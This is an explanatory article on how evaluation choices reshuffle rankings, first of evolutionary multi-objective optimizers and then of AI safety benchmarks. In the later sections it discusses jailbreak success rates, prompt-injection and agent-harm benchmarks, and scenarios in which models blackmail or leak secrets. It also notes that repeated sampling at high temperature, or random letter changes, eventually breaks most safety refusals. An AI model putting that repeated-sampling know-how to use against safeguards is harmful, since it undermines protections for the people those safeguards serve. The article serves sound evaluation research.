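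In *Performance of Decomposition-Based Many-Objective Algorithms Strongly Depends on Pareto Front Shapes*, Ishibuchi, Setoguchi and colleagues made a "minus" version of each problem by multiplying every objective by −1. Minimizing the negated objectives is the same as maximizing the original ones. This swaps best and worst at each corner of the front, so the triangular front of DTLZ1 becomes an inverted triangle.

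They ran eight algorithms on both versions. Seven of the eight use weight vectors, which are lists of non-negative weights, one per objective, that add up to 1.

| Algorithm | How it chooses which solutions to keep |
|---|---|
| NSGA-II | Sorts solutions into levels by dominance, then prefers those in less crowded regions |
| MOEA/D (four versions) | Splits the problem into many single-objective problems, one per weight vector, and keeps the best solution for each |
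| NSGA-III | Sorts by dominance, then spreads solutions over lines set by the weight vectors |
| MOEA/DD | Combines dominance with weight vectors to balance closeness to the front and spread |
| θ-DEA | Assigns each solution to its nearest weight line and compares solutions within each group |

The four versions of MOEA/D differ in how they score a solution. The weighted sum adds up the weighted objectives. The Tchebycheff version takes the largest weighted gap between an objective and the best value found for it. PBI adds a solution's distance along its weight line to five times its distance from the line. Inverted PBI measures from a bad point and gives better scores to solutions farther from it.

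### First places on each suite

The DTLZ selection gives 16 problems and the WFG suite gives 36, counting each problem once with each of 3, 5, 8 and 10 objectives. In 2022 Ishibuchi and colleagues summarized the experiment as the percentage of problems on which each algorithm had the best average score. The table converts these percentages to numbers of problems, with first places by hypervolume before the slash and by IGD after it.

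| Algorithm | DTLZ1-4 (16) | WFG1-9 (36) | Minus-DTLZ1-4 (16) | Minus-WFG1-9 (36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOEA/DD | 12 / 10 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| θ-DEA | 3 / 3 | 24 / 16 | 2 / 0 | 4 / 0 |
| NSGA-III | 1 / 1 | 3 / 6 | 5 / 2 | 14 / 2 |
| NSGA-II | 0 / 0 | 4 / 6 | 3 / 11 | 11 / 25 |
| MOEA/D, all versions | 0 / 2 | 5 / 4 | 6 / 3 | 7 / 9 |

MOEA/DD has the best hypervolume on 75% of the DTLZ problems but on none of their minus versions. NSGA-II, the oldest of the eight algorithms, never comes first on DTLZ1-4 but has the best IGD on 11 of the 16 minus versions.

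On each of the original suites, the same algorithm leads by both hypervolume and IGD, but on each minus suite the leader depends on the indicator. On Minus-WFG1-9, NSGA-III wins most often by hypervolume (38.89% of problems, against 30.56% for NSGA-II), while NSGA-II wins most often by IGD (69.44%, against 5.56% for NSGA-III).

These are shares of first places, so an algorithm that came second on every problem would score zero. They don't show how often NSGA-II beat NSGA-III. Neither came first by hypervolume on 11 of the Minus-WFG problems, so NSGA-II may have beaten NSGA-III by that metric on as many as 22 of the 36. Some strict reversals must have occurred, though. NSGA-III came first on 14 problems by hypervolume, and NSGA-II came first on 25 by IGD. Those counts add up to 39, so on at least three of the 36 problems NSGA-III was ahead of NSGA-II by hypervolume and behind it by IGD.

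### Why evenly spread weights suit a triangular front

With three objectives, a typical algorithm spaces 91 weight vectors evenly over the triangle w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1. Each vector defines a line from the ideal point, which combines the best value of every objective. Each line meets an ordinary triangular front exactly once, so keeping one solution per line produces a well-spread set.

On the flat inverted front, f₁ + f₂ + f₃ = 2 with each objective between 0 and 1, the line for weights w meets the plane of the front at 2w. That point is on the front only if no weight is above 1/2. Of the 91 lines, 10 meet the interior of the front, 18 meet its edge and 63 miss it. With m objectives, the share of the weight space whose lines meet the front is 1/(m − 1)ᵐ⁻¹, which falls from a quarter with three objectives to 1/256 with five.

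In MOEA/D, several weight vectors can share one solution, so the population may contain far fewer distinct solutions than its size allows. NSGA-II avoids this problem because it does not use weight vectors. This does not explain the whole table, though, since NSGA-III uses weight vectors and still ranks first by hypervolume most often on both minus suites.

Ishibuchi and colleagues worried that developers competing for better results on the DTLZ and WFG test problems had overspecialized their algorithms for one shape of Pareto front. On a 15-objective DTLZ2 problem, a single run of MOEA/D with PBI returned almost exactly the set of points used to calculate its IGD.

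Whether this matters outside the test suites depends on which shape is more common in practice. The 2019 paper *Regular Pareto Front Shape is not Realistic* reports that test problems with independently generated objectives had inverted triangular fronts, which supports the view that the inverted shape is more common. Ishibuchi, Matsumoto and colleagues tested NSGA-II on 18 types of problem and found that its performance fell severely on three types, which resemble the frequently used test problems. A 2024 talk by Ishibuchi, *Fair Performance Comparison of Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms*, compared ten algorithms on DTLZ and on DDMOP, a suite of seven real-world problems. NSGA-II was the worst of the ten on DTLZ but good on DDMOP, and the best algorithm on DDMOP, PREA, was not good on DTLZ.

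### When the search stops

On some standard problems, stopping time has little effect on which algorithm wins. The objectives of each DTLZ or WFG problem share a distance function, so an algorithm can reach the front by minimizing that one function. Ishibuchi and colleagues ran three versions of MOEA/D on ten-objective problems for up to 10,000 generations, or rounds of search. The PBI version had the best hypervolume on DTLZ2 no matter when they stopped, and the Tchebycheff version had the best on WFG3.

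HTNY19 is a harder problem that has no shared distance function. Each objective equals one variable minus a tenth of the sum of the others, with a minimum of zero, so lowering one variable improves its own objective but can worsen the rest. With seven objectives, the weighted-sum version had the highest hypervolume of the three versions before generation 20 and the lowest after generation 50, so its rank depends on when the researcher stops the run.

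The weighted sum starts fast because it accepts more new solutions. A small random step from the current solution has about a 1 in 2 chance of improving a weighted sum, however many objectives there are. If the current solution lies on its weight line, the Tchebycheff version accepts only steps that improve every objective, and with seven objectives the chance of that is 1 in 128. Accepting so many solutions hurts the weighted sum later, as many weight vectors end up with the same few solutions. In the seven-objective runs, the number of distinct solutions in the weighted sum's population kept falling.

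With ten objectives, all three versions had a hypervolume of zero for the first 1,000 generations, so a study that stopped there would have reported a tie. By generation 5,000 the weighted sum was far ahead despite its lack of variety, because the other two had still not reached the front and their hypervolume was still zero.

There is no standard stopping time for comparing algorithms. Ishibuchi cites influential papers with budgets of 100 to 260, 22,750 to 405,000, and 1 million to 230 million solution evaluations. These budgets suit different kinds of problem, such as those where each evaluation requires a computationally intensive simulation, but a ranking from one range may not hold in another.

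### How many solutions the algorithm keeps

Researchers usually give all algorithms the same population size, since a larger set of solutions tends to have a higher hypervolume. Ishibuchi and colleagues tested this practice on a five-objective WFG3 problem with MOEA/D (Tchebycheff), NSGA-III, MOEA/DD and θ-DEA. Each had 210,000 evaluations, which allows 1,000 generations for a population of 210 but about 35 for a population of 5,985. MOEA/D was the worst of the four with a population of 210 and the best with 5,985.

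The size of the final set does not explain this result. Choosing 210 solutions from each final population by a method that favours high hypervolume barely changed the scores. When the 210 were chosen instead from all the solutions each algorithm had evaluated during its run, MOEA/D performed well at every population size. With a small population, it had found good solutions and later discarded them. The other three algorithms searched less well as the population grew because they had fewer generations to approach the front.

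The usual comparison at 210 therefore ranks final populations correctly but is misleading about search ability. Which ranking matters depends on whether the user will see only the final population or can choose from a record of the whole search.

### A ranking that mostly held

These experiments show how far a ranking can move, but they were designed to find problems and settings that would move it. *When the implementation matters more than the algorithm* (Ambrosini, 2026) measures how much such choices matter in an engineering task, the design of a small office in Stuttgart. The design has 22 variables, including insulation thickness, window height and shading position. The objectives are low energy demand, little overheating and plenty of daylight. A machine-learning model replaces the building simulation, so every optimizer gets the same result for the same design.

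The study compared 18 configurations (particular implementations of algorithms) from three plug-ins for the design program Grasshopper and from Python libraries. All except RBFMOpt, a model-based method that had 500 evaluations, had 5,000, split between population and generations in three ways: 20 × 250, 40 × 125 and 100 × 50. Ambrosini ran the plug-in configurations five times each and the library ones 30 times, and fixed the statistics and the rule for the reference point before the final runs.

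| Change to the evaluation | Kendall's tau between rankings |
|---|---|
| Hypervolume with a different reference point | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| IGD+ instead of hypervolume | 0.56 to 0.69 |
| IGD+ with one plug-in's solutions removed from the best-known front | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| Hypervolume of the final population instead of all evaluated solutions | 0.69 to 0.85 |

Moving the reference point barely changed the hypervolume ranking. The 17 configurations form 136 pairs, so a Kendall's tau of 0.94 means that two rankings order about four pairs differently, and a tau of 0.56 means about 30. IGD+ and hypervolume ranked the same configurations at the top and bottom but ordered the middle differently, because IGD+ gave better scores there to evenly spread solutions.

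One likely reason the ranking stayed stable is that the configurations differed widely in quality. The weakest were about 20% behind the best in hypervolume, and a modest change in the reference point is unlikely to close that gap. By contrast, the four sets of 66 solutions whose order changed so easily all lay on the front and differed only in arrangement. The result also comes from one design problem and one alternative reference point, so it does not show that the choice is safe on inverted fronts in general.

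Ambrosini has a conflict of interest as the developer of SilverHawk, the plug-in that supplied nine of the 18 configurations, including the top two, and most of the points on the best-known front. IGD+ measures distances from that front, so it could have favoured SilverHawk. A test with SilverHawk's solutions removed hardly changed the IGD+ ranking, which largely rules out this bias. The test does not rule out that Ambrosini had tuned SilverHawk to similar buildings, a possibility the study acknowledges.

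Other choices mattered more than the reference point. The study's four implementations of NSGA-II differed by up to 5% in hypervolume after correction for multiple tests, while three library algorithms from different families were within about 3% of one another. SilverHawk's NSGA-II had a median hypervolume 5.2% higher than that of the Opossum plug-in at 20 × 250 and 4.1% lower at 100 × 50. Only the second difference was statistically significant, so the evidence for a true reversal is only suggestive. Advice to use NSGA-II with a population of 100 may therefore be good for one program and bad for another.

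Measuring the budget in minutes instead of evaluations reversed another result. RBFMOpt led every other configuration after 500 evaluations, but these took 2.7 minutes, long enough for a typical population-based configuration to complete about 3,200. By then, the median run of OSPREY, SilverHawk's leading configuration, was 7.6% ahead of RBFMOpt. It makes sense to count evaluations when each one needs a slow simulation, but to count minutes when a fast model replaces the simulation.

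Rankings also carried over only partly from standard test functions to the building problem. Spearman's rho between the average ranks on five test functions and the ranks on the building problem was 0.76. The weak configurations were mostly weak on both, but the two best on the building problem averaged eighth and tenth place on the test functions.

Many of these differences would not matter to an architect. Ambrosini looked for the lowest energy demand each configuration could reach while meeting set limits on overheating and daylight. Fourteen of the 18 came within 2 kWh per square metre per year of the best, a gap smaller than the model's error of 2.84. On this measure the library algorithm SMS-EMOA rose from eighth to third, because more of its solutions lay in the region where the limits applied.

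### What researchers do about it

In their 2022 recommendations, Ishibuchi and colleagues address each of these choices. They advise comparing algorithms at several stopping times and population sizes, and selecting the same number of solutions from all those each algorithm evaluated. As with indicators, they recommend using several kinds of test problem. These should include realistic problems and vary in the shape of the front and how hard it is to reach. Ishibuchi and colleagues expect this advice to produce conflicting results, and they doubt that any one algorithm will win on every kind of problem. They also propose a system that recommends an algorithm based on the features of the problem.

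Conflicts are harder to avoid when the user wants only part of the front. Some algorithms search for solutions near a target, which is a set of desired objective values. Tanabe and Li (2023), in *Quality Indicators for Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point*, ranked six such algorithms by 16 indicators on a two-objective DTLZ2 problem. R-NSGA-II was the best by the EH indicator and the worst by five others, while g-NSGA-II was the worst by EH and the best or joint best by nine others.

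EH rewards closeness to the target and can favour a tight cluster of solutions. The five indicators that rank R-NSGA-II last are versions of hypervolume and IGD, which also reward spread. The indicators also define the region of interest differently. One definition is the part of the front nearest the target, and another is the points that dominate the target or are dominated by it. Tanabe and Li advise choosing the region first, then an algorithm and an indicator that both focus on it.

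Another response is to keep all the indicators and use Pareto dominance to rank the algorithms. *A Novel Pareto-optimal Ranking Method for Comparing Multi-objective Optimization Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues, 2024) treats each run of an algorithm as a point with ten coordinates, one per indicator. The non-dominated runs form the first level, the non-dominated runs among the rest form the second, and so on. Algorithms with more runs in the top levels rank higher, and the method has four formulas for weighing the levels.

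Ibrahim and colleagues applied their dominance-based ranking method to ten algorithms from a 2018 competition, with 900 runs per algorithm. The competition had used only hypervolume and IGD, and ranked CVEA3 first and fastCAR sixth. When the method used ten indicators, fastCAR came first by all four formulas and CVEA3 came fourth on average. When they restricted the method to hypervolume and IGD, CVEA3 was first again and fastCAR was fifth, so the change of winner came mainly from the added indicators rather than from ranking by dominance.

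This method puts no explicit weights on the indicators, but the choice of indicators still acts as a weighting. Five of the ten measure only how the solutions are spread, so an algorithm can do well on them without getting close to the front. Adding an indicator also makes dominance rarer, because a non-dominated run stays non-dominated unless it ties exactly with another run on all the earlier indicators. In this experiment, about two thirds of all runs were in the first level. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could game the method by tuning an algorithm to excel on one indicator, so that no other run could dominate it. They suggest a stricter comparison that takes into account how many indicators favour each run.

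## Scoring the same model outputs with different formulas

The closest parallel in AI safety to a disagreement between hypervolume and IGD is rescoring the same model outputs with a different formula. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. The audit ran up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Its results for the R-Judge benchmark are detailed enough to score the same answers in several ways.

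### Four scores for one set of judgements

R-Judge tests whether a model recognizes danger by having it label traces, stored records of what an agent did, as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues used a version with 571 traces. The answer key marks 301 (52.7%) as unsafe and 270 as safe.

Recall is the share of unsafe traces that the model labels unsafe. Specificity is the share of benign traces that it labels benign, and balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. R-Judge's headline metric is F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of traces labelled unsafe that really are unsafe. If π is the share of unsafe traces in the benchmark, R is recall and S is specificity, then

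F1 = 2πR / (πR + π + (1 − π)(1 − S)).

A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its score is

F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

For R-Judge, this is 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five distinguish unsafe traces from benign ones to some extent.

Unlike F1, balanced accuracy does not reward a program for guessing "unsafe" more often. A program that ignores the trace and answers "unsafe" with probability q has a recall of q and a specificity of 1 − q, so its balanced accuracy is always 0.5. Its F1 is 2πq/(π + q), where π is the share of traces that are unsafe. This rises with q, so the program gets its best F1 by always answering "unsafe". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that statisticians already knew this about F1. Their contribution is to show that it affects the ranking of real models.

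IGD can rank a dominated option above the one that dominates it, but F1 and balanced accuracy never do. Improving recall or specificity never lowers either score, so F1 and balanced accuracy can disagree only when one model has higher recall and the other has higher specificity.

### Pairs of models that change places

Wang and colleagues list specificity and balanced accuracy for 18 models. Recall is twice the balanced accuracy minus the specificity, and F1 can be calculated from the formula above, so the last two columns are approximate for the four models.

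| Model | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Always "unsafe" | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

o3-mini beats DeepSeek-V3 on specificity and loses on balanced accuracy, which is a strict reversal. Sampling error is an unlikely cause, since both gaps are more than four standard errors wide if the two models' results are independent. The models simply make different mistakes. o3-mini rarely raises a false alarm but misses 45% of the unsafe traces, while DeepSeek-V3 misses 16% and raises a false alarm on 14% of the benign ones. On a weighted average of recall and specificity, o3-mini leads only if recall has less than about 27% of the weight.

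Few people would use specificity as the only measure of safety, because a program that always answers "benign" gets a perfect score. The reversal between GPT-4.1-nano and Llama-3.1-8B is more troubling because it involves two common summary metrics. GPT-4.1-nano has the higher balanced accuracy, but Llama-3.1-8B has a much higher F1. Llama-3.1-8B's F1 is level with o3-mini's, even though Llama-3.1-8B labels 96% of the benign traces unsafe and o3-mini labels only 3% of them unsafe.

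F1 also depends on the share of traces that are unsafe. The next table shows each model's F1 at other shares, assuming its recall and specificity stay the same.

| Share of unsafe traces | o3-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.1-8B | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.19 | o3-mini |
| 52.7% (R-Judge) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.95 | Llama-3.1-8B |

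Each of the three models ranks first at some mix of safe and unsafe traces. The share of unsafe traces implicitly sets how much each kind of error counts, so it can change the ranking, as the choice of reference point can with hypervolume. Balanced accuracy would rank the models in the same order in every row.

### Whether the score tracks general knowledge

The metric also affects what researchers conclude about the benchmark itself. Researchers often worry that safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing 20 models' R-Judge results with their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

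| R-Judge metric | Spearman's rho with MMLU | Spearman's rho with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.16 | 0.07 |

A researcher using F1 would conclude that R-Judge largely tracks general knowledge, while one using specificity would find almost no connection. Wang and colleagues note that F1 and balanced accuracy depend on how well a model recognizes unsafe traces, and specificity does not. This can't fully explain the difference, because recall alone has a weaker correlation than balanced accuracy. Recall and specificity each depend partly on how readily a model answers "unsafe", which may have little to do with knowledge. Balanced accuracy averages the two, which cancels much of this tendency and leaves the ability to tell safe traces from unsafe ones.

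These correlations also depend on which models are included. With the first nine models, the correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85. In another comparison, Wang and colleagues measured how often 18 models avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. After adjusting for general knowledge, the correlation between this rate and R-Judge was +0.41 when R-Judge was scored by specificity and −0.46 when it was scored by recall, though neither result was statistically significant.

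### Which outputs count

A formula also needs a rule for outputs that the scoring program cannot interpret. InjecAgent, another benchmark in the audit, tests whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. The scoring program could interpret 248 of GPT-4.1-nano's 300 outputs, and 15 of those were successful attacks. It could interpret all 300 of o3-mini's outputs, and 38 were successful attacks.

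| Treatment of invalid outputs | GPT-4.1-nano, attacks resisted | o3-mini, attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Count them as safe | 95.0% | 87.3% |
| Count them as successful attacks | 77.7% | 87.3% |

Counting every invalid output as a successful attack gives a worst-case score. GPT-4.1-nano would fall behind only if more than 23 of its 52 invalid outputs should count as successful attacks. Excluding invalid outputs also treats models unequally, because those with less general knowledge tended to produce more of them, so the usual score covers less of their behaviour.

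AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, scores agents by how much of each task they complete, regardless of whether they refuse. An agent that tries to do harm and fails therefore counts as safe. Wang and colleagues also used a different judge to measure how often 19 models refused in the same stored responses. Spearman's rho between the refusal rate and the official safety score was 0.69, so the two rankings were similar but far from identical.

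*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula designed to avoid giving an agent credit for incompetence. The benchmark pairs each of 212 risky programming tasks with a harmless twin that needs the same skills. A risky task counts toward an agent's score only if the agent completes the twin in all four runs. The agent then fails the risky task if it does harm in any of four runs. With the agent program Mini-SWE-agent, the small model Qwen3.5-4B qualified on 132 tasks and did harm on 129 of them. GPT-5.5 qualified on 209 and did harm on 143.

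The official attack success rates are therefore 97.7% for Qwen3.5-4B and 68.4% for GPT-5.5. If the tasks that did not qualify counted as safe, the rates would be 61% and 67%, and Qwen3.5-4B would look safer. The official formula better measures whether an agent avoids harm when it can do the work. Dividing by all 212 tasks better measures how much harm the agent does overall, but only roughly, because an agent may do harm on a task even after failing its twin.

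### What an attack success rate counts

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that comparisons of attack success rate (ASR) often don't support the conclusions researchers draw about which system is safer. One reason is that ASR is usually the share of goals (harmful requests) on which an attack succeeds, not the share of attempts, and studies combine several attempts at one goal in different ways.

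Suppose an evaluator tries three attacks on each of three goals, and each attack succeeds on one goal, a different one each time. Three formulas are possible:

| Formula | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of all responses that are unsafe | 3 of 9, or 33% |
| Share of goals with at least one unsafe response | 3 of 3, or 100% |
| Success rate of the best single attack across all goals | 1 of 3, or 33% |

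Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies have used the name "Top-1" for two metrics, the share of goals with at least one success and the success rate of the best single attack.

Changing the formula can also reverse the order of two models. Suppose model A always gives an unsafe response to 10 of 100 prompts and never to the other 90. Model B gives an unsafe response to any prompt with probability 0.05, independently each time. An evaluator sends every prompt to each model ten times, for 1,000 responses per model. A gives 100 unsafe responses and B gives about 50, so B looks safer by the share of unsafe responses. But the share of prompts with at least one unsafe response is 10% for A and about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) for B, so A looks safer by that formula.

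| Attempts per prompt | A, prompts with an unsafe response | B, prompts with an unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 10% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |

The ranking reverses at the third attempt. A's failures all fall on the same prompts, so repeating the prompts adds no new ones, whereas B's are spread out, so each repetition adds more. Neither model dominates the other, since A is worse on 10 prompts and better on 90. A model with a lower chance of failure on every prompt would have a lower expected failure rate for any number of attempts.

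### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of attack success rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate quantities that are sensible to compare. A medical study that compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one would fail this condition. The second, measurement validity, is that the rates estimate those quantities accurately. This requires prompts that represent the intended harm and a judge whose errors do not favour one system.

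Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a large study of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Only one prompt was clearly a request for something the relevant usage policy prohibits, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless.

They also give an example of an incoherent comparison. A 2023 study by Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for a rival called GCG, both against Llama 2 13B Chat. For Generation Exploitation, the study sampled 392 responses per prompt under 49 combinations of settings and then judged the most promising one. For GCG, which adds an optimized string of characters to the prompt, it sampled only one response. Even if each response had only a 1% chance of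 being unsafe, 392 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of producing at least one unsafe response.

To separate the effect of the settings from that of repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under every combination of settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily with temperature. Raising the temperature reduced the chance of success on many prompts but lifted it slightly above zero on others, which made the model less like A and more like B.

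In a further test, Llama 2 7B Chat received 160 unmodified prompts 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response was judged unsafe. In the study that supplied the prompts, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, and most had stayed below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but simple repetition is a strong baseline that new attacks should have to beat.

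Rankings can reverse even when both conditions are met. Comparing models A and B is coherent after one attempt on each or after ten on each, but not after one on A and ten on B. The two coherent comparisons rank the models in opposite orders. Which one to use depends on the threat. A single attempt reasonably represents a user who asks once, and many attempts reasonably represent an attacker who can automate the requests.

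### Evidence from repeated attempts

Such reversals do occur in experiments, although the clearest examples concern rankings of attacks rather than models. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini using 159 HarmBench requests. On a single attempt, ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial endings for prompts, succeeded more often than an attack that randomly changes letters and capitalization. The random attack had overtaken ADV-LLM by 15 attempts, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

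They explain this by the spread of success probabilities across requests, which they model with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts N, the share of requests that the attack has not broken shrinks in proportion to N^−α. When many requests have a success probability close to zero, α is small and the share it has broken rises slowly. A score from one attempt gives only the average probability, which is not enough to predict how fast that share will grow.

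Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, reversed the order of two attacks on the model Vicuna-7B by changing how many responses each could collect. DeepInception, which wraps a request in a fictional story, rose from 32% with one response to 66% with five. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the prompt fell from 64% with five separate searches to 16% with one. The evidence is weaker than it looks because cutting the number of searches also changed which prompts the rewriting attack explored, and nobody repeated the full experiment. The overall order of the three models tested did not reverse.

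*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that taking more samples per prompt led to "systematic re-ranking" of models. Several models that looked about equally safe on an ordinary benchmark had markedly different failure rates when the same prompts were repeated.

The number of attempts can greatly change the attack success rate measured for a single model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, succeeded in coding tests 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after one hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success against every target, the rates would be 38% after ten and 99% after one hundred. The slower rise suggests that the model's weaknesses were concentrated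 in some of the tests, although the attempts were not independent because the attacks adapted as they went. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends fixing the numbers of attempts in advance and reporting the results for all of them, so that evaluators cannot pick a favourable one afterwards.

### One name for several formulas

Readers could allow for these differences if each formula had its own name. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026 and recorded how each metric works. Familiar names often turned out to cover different calculations:

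| Name | What it can mean |
|---|---|
| Safety score | Never revealing forbidden information; an equally weighted score for personalized safety; a weighted score for medical safety |
| Attack success | Raw frequency of success; success counted once per strategy; severity of the harm; reduction in vulnerability after a defence |
| F1 | Detection of harmful messages, of unsupported factual claims, or of unfaithful reasoning |
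| Composite score | Equal weights; weights by subject; more weight for certain difficulty levels; a strict order of priorities |

Solanke selected these examples and did not count how many metrics in the catalogue share a name in this way, so the extent of the problem is unknown. Some of the differences are obvious once a reader knows what each benchmark tests, but others are easy to miss, especially with refusal rates. A high refusal rate is good on a benchmark of harmful requests but bad on OR-Bench, which measures refusals of harmless ones. A table that sorted models by "refusal rate" could therefore put the best model first or last, depending on which benchmark the numbers came from.

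## Changing the judge, its instructions or its threshold

Changing the judge can change a model's score even if the responses and the formula stay the same. Experiments from 2026 show that it can move a model's unsafe rate by more than 20 points. The order of the models changes less often, and mostly in the middle of the ranking.

### From a response to a label

Early evaluators often searched responses for telltale keywords, which can miss harmful replies. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) gives the example of a reply that it is fine "if just a few hours", which contains no alarming words but is harmful if the user asked about leaving a one-year-old home alone. The paper proposed having GPT-4 read the request, the response and a usage policy, then score the response from 1 (best) to 5 (full compliance with a request that violates the policy).

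Evaluators set different thresholds on scales of this kind. Khan and Hadfield-Menell counted 4 and above as unsafe, while *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) counts 3 and above. In that paper's rubric, a 3 means that the model offers related content without precautions, and a 4 means that it includes some prohibited content, so a threshold of 4 would not count carelessness alone as unsafe.

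Suppose two models each answer 100 requests:

| Judge's score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 65 | 80 |
| 3 | 30 | 5 |
| 4 or 5 | 5 | 15 |

With the threshold at 4, A's unsafe rate is 5% and B's is 15%. Lowering the threshold to 3 raises the rates to 35% and 20% respectively, which reverses the ranking.

The threshold works much like hypervolume's reference point. The end solutions add nothing to the hypervolume when the reference point sits at the very edge of the front, just as A's 30 careless responses add nothing to its unsafe rate when the threshold is 4. A similar safeguard applies, since a model with fewer responses than the other at or above each score from 2 to 5 ranks as safer at any threshold.

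The wording of a rubric can also move the boundary between safe and unsafe. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that four judge models changed between 32% and 70.5% of their verdicts when a lenient rubric replaced a strict one, almost always from unsafe to safe. This resembles raising a threshold, but a new judge model or rubric can change which of two responses looks worse, and moving a reference point has no equivalent effect.

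### Five prompt sets crossed with five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared the effect of the scorer with that of the prompts. They split each of their five benchmarks into a prompt set and a scorer, then ran every prompt set with every scorer. This gave 25 combinations, five of which are the benchmarks as released. A scorer combines the judge model, rubric, scale, threshold and any worked examples, so the experiment cannot show which of these matters most.

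They tested 13 open models. Four are general-purpose models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, released in 2024 and 2025. Three are "abliterated" models, which have been altered to stop them refusing. The other six are popular fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further, in some cases for finance or medicine.

The scorers gave very different results on the same responses to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts:

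| Scorer | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
| HarmEval | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% |

Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of their ranking comparisons because it labels nearly everything unsafe and so barely separates the models.

Changing the scorer while keeping the same prompts produced a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points in a model's unsafe rate, compared with 9.9 points for changing the prompts while keeping the same scorer. The scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, with a p-value of 0.05, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive.

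JailbreakBench's scorer varied least across prompt sets, with an average standard deviation of 0.056, compared with 0.142 for StrongREJECT's. The researchers attribute this stability to its strict threshold. The scorer also labels few responses unsafe, which leaves its rates less room to vary. The scorers disagreed most on HarmEval's prompts. HarmEval's makers selected prompts for toxic language, whereas StrongREJECT's makers selected requests with specific, checkable answers.

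Models at the ends of the ranking mostly kept their places. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the three abliterated models were always among the four least safe. In the middle, the fine-tuned model WiroAI-Finance moved across nine positions, and two others moved across six. These ranges come from changing both prompts and scorers, so they cannot be attributed to the judge alone. Each range also depends only on the two most extreme of 20 conditions. The standard deviation of WiroAI-Finance's rank was about 2.6 positions, still the highest of any model.

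### Agreement on fraud, disagreement on privacy

Khan and Hadfield-Menell then looked at ten types of harm separately, using a method that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959. If two benchmarks both measure safety against fraud, their fraud rankings should resemble each other. They should resemble each other more than a benchmark's fraud ranking resembles its own rankings for other harms. The table gives the average Spearman's rho for both comparisons, for six of the ten types:

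| Type of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

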